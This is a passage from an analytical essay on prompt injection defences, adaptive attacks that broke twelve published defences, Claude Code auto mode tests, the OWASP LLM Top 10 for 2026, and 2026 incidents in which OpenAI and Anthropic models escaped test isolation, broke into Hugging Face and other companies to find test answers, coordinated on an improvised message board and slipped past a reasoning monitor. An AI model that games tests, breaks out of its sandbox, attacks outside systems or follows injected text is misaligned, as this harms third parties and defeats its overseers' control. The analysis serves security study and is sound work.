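David C recommends limiting what the system can do with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. One simple rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C concludes, the task may not be a good use for a language model. In his example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A recruiter who reads every approved CV can tolerate that risk, but a bank whose model pays incoming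 invoices automatically probably can't tolerate a similar one.

David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches for safer defaults to spread.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt injection attack into seven steps, six of which come after the injection. Malicious text enters the system, a jailbreak overrides the model's safety training, and the attack finds out what the system is connected to. It then stores itself somewhere it will persist, such as the agent's memory, fetches new instructions from the internet, spreads to other systems, and does damage. In one demonstration, researchers hid a prompt in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened the video-calling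 program Zoom and streamed the user's camera. That attack did not need to find out what the assistant was connected to or fetch new instructions.

Schneier and colleagues want defenders to assume that the injection will succeed and to stop the attack at a later step. This gives defenders several chances to stop a long attack but fewer to stop a short one. The agent in the GitHub case read the request and published the private information within one task, without being jailbroken or storing anything for later. To stop it, a defender would have had to restrict what the agent could read or publish, as David C also advises.

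### Why 95% is a failing grade

Vendors sell "guardrail" products that try to detect injections. Willison says these vendors almost always claim to catch about 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in twenty attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

A claim that a product catches 95% of attacks normally means that it blocked 95% of the attacks in some test collection. Real attempts are not independent of each other, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who can get hold of the product can test attacks on it privately and use only one that gets through, so the first real attempt may well work. But an attacker who has to practise on the live system leaves traces. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal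 an attack while someone is still refining it.

In September 2025 *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who used extra iron because they couldn't trust its quality. Willison mostly agreed, but not about security, where attackers deliberately look for weak spots.

### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but those tests used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks not designed for the specific defence. Carlini had seen the same problem earlier with the broken image defences.

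The team followed each defence's original test procedure as far as possible, but let attackers adapt to the defence and gave them plenty of computing power.

| Type of defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra wording or markers keep the model on its task | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
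| Filtering (4) | A separate model detects malicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Secret knowledge (2) | A hidden check reveals when text has hijacked the model | Above 80% for one; 76% for the other, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

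These figures show how often a determined attacker eventually gets through, but they are a poor guide to the odds that a single attempt succeeds. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who could see the detector's confidence score in the filtering tests. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. None of the twelve defences was a system built so that an injected instruction cannot trigger anything important. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Carlini co-wrote, aims to do this, and Willison considers it one of the few credible approaches.

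Nasr and colleagues hoped that better testing would lead to reliable defences, but Willison did not expect any soon because the existing ones had failed so completely.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Ten months later there was much better news for defenders. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's programming agent would have an automated classifier check each action instead of asking the user to approve it.

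There was strong evidence against relying on users to approve commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and after fifty or more requests the rate was about 5%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, which still falls short of Willison's standard.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

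If the 720 attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. This falls below 5% once p is above roughly 0.4%, so 0.4% is a reasonable upper bound on the success rate. But each scenario was run ten times, and if a model that resists a scenario once will nearly always resist it again, the test is closer to 72 observations than 720, and the bound rises to about 4%. An attacker would need about 170 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success at a 0.4% rate, and about 17 at 4%.

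Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Those attacks were reasonably strong, since 19% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% when OpenAI's own automatic review was on. Trajectory Labs also withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. However, it had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models under test. One of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% once the attackers adapted. Carlini, who co-wrote that paper, is also listed as a contributor to Anthropic's announcement.

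The result probably reflects the models more than auto mode, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with the permission checks switched off. The classifier did less well when the safety research company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

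An Anthropic employee joked that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted that programming agents would suffer a security disaster in 2026, and hoped he was wrong. He could not see how auto mode would stop an attack in which the agent follows a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions and runs a second, malicious package.

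Attackers who could choose their own methods had already provided some evidence. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* include a public challenge from June 2026, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than those in the Trajectory Labs test. Willison took this as a sign that the AI companies' training was making injections much harder, but he still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

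In late August Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for his work on prompt injection, got Claude Code to run malicious software in auto mode with Opus 5. The main attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of another worked in three of five and four of five, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were small. Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is far above either bound from the Trajectory Labs test. Anthropic had not publicly addressed the finding, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

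*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, and auto mode blocked the command. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction. It ran an innocent-looking program in a folder where the attacker had planted a harmful file. The 720 attempts tested something slightly different, so Rehberger's attack does not strictly contradict their results, although the user's computer would be just as compromised. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach, and Willison agrees.

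## Harm without an attacker: the OWASP list, the 2026 incidents and Bruce Schneier

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is best known for ranking the weaknesses of ordinary web software. Its GenAI Security Project publishes a similar ranking for applications built on large language models (LLMs). According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the latest edition, published in early August 2026. The project's sponsors include companies that sell AI security products.

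Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from one security vendor, lists the ten entries and shows how far each has moved since 2025.

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data | 2 |
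| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on from a third party is faulty or malicious | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model itself | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use far more computing time or money than the operator planned for | 10 |
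| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a believable but wrong output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions and tool descriptions meant only for the model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the document search that feeds the model let attackers plant or extract text | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

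Several of these entries don't require an attacker, although most bring one to mind. For example, an agent stuck in a loop can run up a huge bill.

### Votes and incidents

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

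Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so few clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti goes further and tells its readers that low counts mean the defences are working.

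That may be right, but the count can't show it. The number could be low because defences work, because attackers have not yet tried, or because victims never noticed. To tell these apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people had attempted and how many applications they could have reached, and a list of reported incidents contains neither figure. The count also depends on how incidents are classified. If a hidden instruction makes an agent email out customer records, the case is prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, so recording it under only one label undercounts the other two.

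The weights don't fully explain the result either. If the project had taken a weighted average of each entry's two ranks, prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, for which Invicti reports full agreement between the vote and the data, would have scored about 2 and taken the top spot. So the project must have used something more detailed than ranks, such as the size of each entry's vote, or made an allowance for prompt injection, as Invicti's account suggests.

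Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, also from a security vendor, takes this as a sign that practitioners focus too much on attackers, since a model can be wrong without anyone attacking it. That is plausible, but Mend.io also calls such failures the most expensive, which a count of incidents can't establish. In Invicti's example, a programming assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer wastes three hours looking for it.

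### Excessive agency

Excessive agency is the entry closest to what safety researchers call misalignment. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It lists hallucination and prompt injection as common triggers. The list doesn't include a model pursuing its own aims, but the definition is broad enough to cover that. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 2026 entry in much the same terms.

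OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer installs an add-on for reading mail that can also send it, and a malicious email gets the assistant to forward private messages to an attacker. A read-only add-on, a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented this. OWASP also recommends that the mail service and other connected systems check each request against their own rules. Like the mail server that rejects every external message, these measures work regardless of why the assistant tries to send one.

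But a permission is excessive only if the task doesn't need it. An agent that answers customers' complaints has to be able to write to customers. If it lies to them to close complaints faster, it causes harm with a permission that OWASP would let it keep. Restricting permissions also doesn't stop a model from deliberately doing poor work, because that requires no extra access.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected to the whole idea of limiting an agent's powers. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", he told ReversingLabs, provided it is "pointed at the right thing". He argued that a restricted AI system can't repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He is right that an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, but a read-only login blocks every attempt to send, whether or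 not anyone predicted it. The developer also doesn't know whether the agent is pointed at the right thing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OWASP's remedies limit the powers that developers give a model, but in an incident disclosed in July 2026, models obtained powers nobody meant them to have. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later and disclosed this on 21 July.

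The test contributed to the incident. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident on a message board they had improvised without permission. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they found it. The extra effort did not improve their scores.

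OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three break-ins it announced on 30 July. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.

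Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything. A database that depends on victims' reports would have had no record of those attacks. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

### Poor isolation or misaligned models

A security specialist can explain most of this without asking what the models were trying to do. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that their task did not need, a clear case of excessive permissions. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, drew the lesson in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, saying, "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls." A ChinaTalk interview with Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, discusses the "grad student lab" security culture at companies racing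 to release models.

On 30 July Anthropic largely agreed with this view. It called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems around them were simulated, and Anthropic accepted that reasoning as genuine.

By September Anthropic had changed its view. For a new assessment, it reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

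Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased, because it had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The earlier explanation persisted. The next day, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported the new assessment as a case where the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it".

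Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases and no goal beyond the assigned task, which distinguishes them from the scheming that many safety researchers fear. But when Anthropic tried out a monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's biased reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's assessment leaves out an incident from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

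Poor isolation made the harm possible, but the models also differed in how likely they were to cause it. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through the same scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Training is a likely source. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it had misbehaved less before this training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. A company that only restricted its models' permissions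 would have no reason to look for this problem in training, and would keep producing models that test the restrictions.

Isolation was still the quickest remedy, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. It also now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to work.

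### Schneier's genies

Schneier calls this genie behaviour, meaning that an AI system does what people ask but in ways they did not expect or want. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), an essay for *Foreign Policy*, compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. The essay also mentions the paperclip maximiser, an AI safety thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results. Schneier writes that OpenAI can now add a rule that stealing the answers doesn't count, but that human language always leaves goals underspecified, so a clever AI system can find another loophole.

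On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, Schneier and Barath Raghavan had proposed measuring the problem. Their article, collected in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), defines a "Genie coefficient" as the distance between what someone asks an AI to do and their unspoken assumptions about how it should do it. For example, if you ask a friend to get you coffee, you don't have to tell them not to bring raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger.

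A tester could measure that distance by setting tasks that have a shortcut most people would consider out of bounds, leaving the shortcut out of the instructions, and counting how often a model takes it. Anthropic's 80% and 30% are roughly scores of this kind. They are hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A low score on everyday requests would also be weak evidence of how a model behaves in the worst case, such as a task with no legitimate solution.

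The genie comparison fits some cases better than others. In September Raghavan and Schneier described an agent that took a request too literally and got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Schneier explained the Hugging Face attack in a similar way, writing that the model didn't understand the difference between solving the problems and stealing the solutions. Four weeks later OpenAI published extracts from the agents' reasoning. One agent had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then that it still needed a solution. Another wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the group. The comparison fits that agent poorly, because by its own account it had left its task rather than taken it too literally.

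### Is control futile?

In the same essay, Schneier argues that attempts to control AI are all futile, whether they limit models to selected users, restrict exports, block certain requests, mandate kill switches or pause research. Most of these apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run on their own computers. He points out that the Czech company Aisle had matched the vulnerability-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness, and that the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a free model that rivals American ones.

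Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face wanted help analysing the attack, the cybersecurity restrictions on the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models kept it from using them, so it used a Chinese model. Schneier therefore wants policy to shift to defence, starting with a clear US government commitment not to ban models with advanced cyber capabilities.

This is a strong argument about criminals who can download a model, but it is an odd lesson to draw from the OpenAI incident, where there was no criminal and the models were running under the control of the company that made them. Keeping a particular agent off the internet is worthwhile even though it may well be futile to keep a capability from everyone in the world. OWASP's advice depends on this kind of restriction. In its September announcement, Wilson said that security teams should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled,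 and put "enforceable controls" around what it can access, decide and do.

Schneier's own plan needs such controls, because an AI system that defends a network can also behave like a genie. An agent ordered to stop an intrusion by any means might do so by taking a hospital's patient records offline. His views are consistent if "control" means control over who gets the technology. The Genie coefficient would then help defenders decide which agent to trust and how much to let it do.

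### Extinction and corporate power

Schneier now cites the paperclip maximiser, but he has not treated extinction as the main danger. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He explained in a blog post that June that he did not think AI would wipe out humanity. He thought the risk was similar to those other two, and so worth taking seriously without panicking. A few months later he and Nathan Sanders wrote in *The New York Times* that the AI debate had three factions (doomsayers, reformers worried about present harms, and "warriors" worried about national security), all of which wanted power.

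Schneier's main concern is still power. In a July 2026 *Guardian* article, he and Sanders called the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "society's greatest risk". This is compatible with his worry about genies, since those companies decide how carefully to train and isolate their models. But he also expects the companies' money to neuter any national rules, which is hard to reconcile with his and Sanders's proposal in August that the US nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. The condition may resolve the conflict, because companies that investors had abandoned would have less money to resist with.

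The July incidents give some support to his concern about the companies' power. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knows about the Hugging Face attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. No existing frontier AI policy would have required them to tell even a government. The first explanation of Anthropic's incidents also came from the company itself, which abandoned it within six weeks. Outsiders have since gained some access. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an investigation of the OpenAI incident. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its transcripts and talk to its staff.
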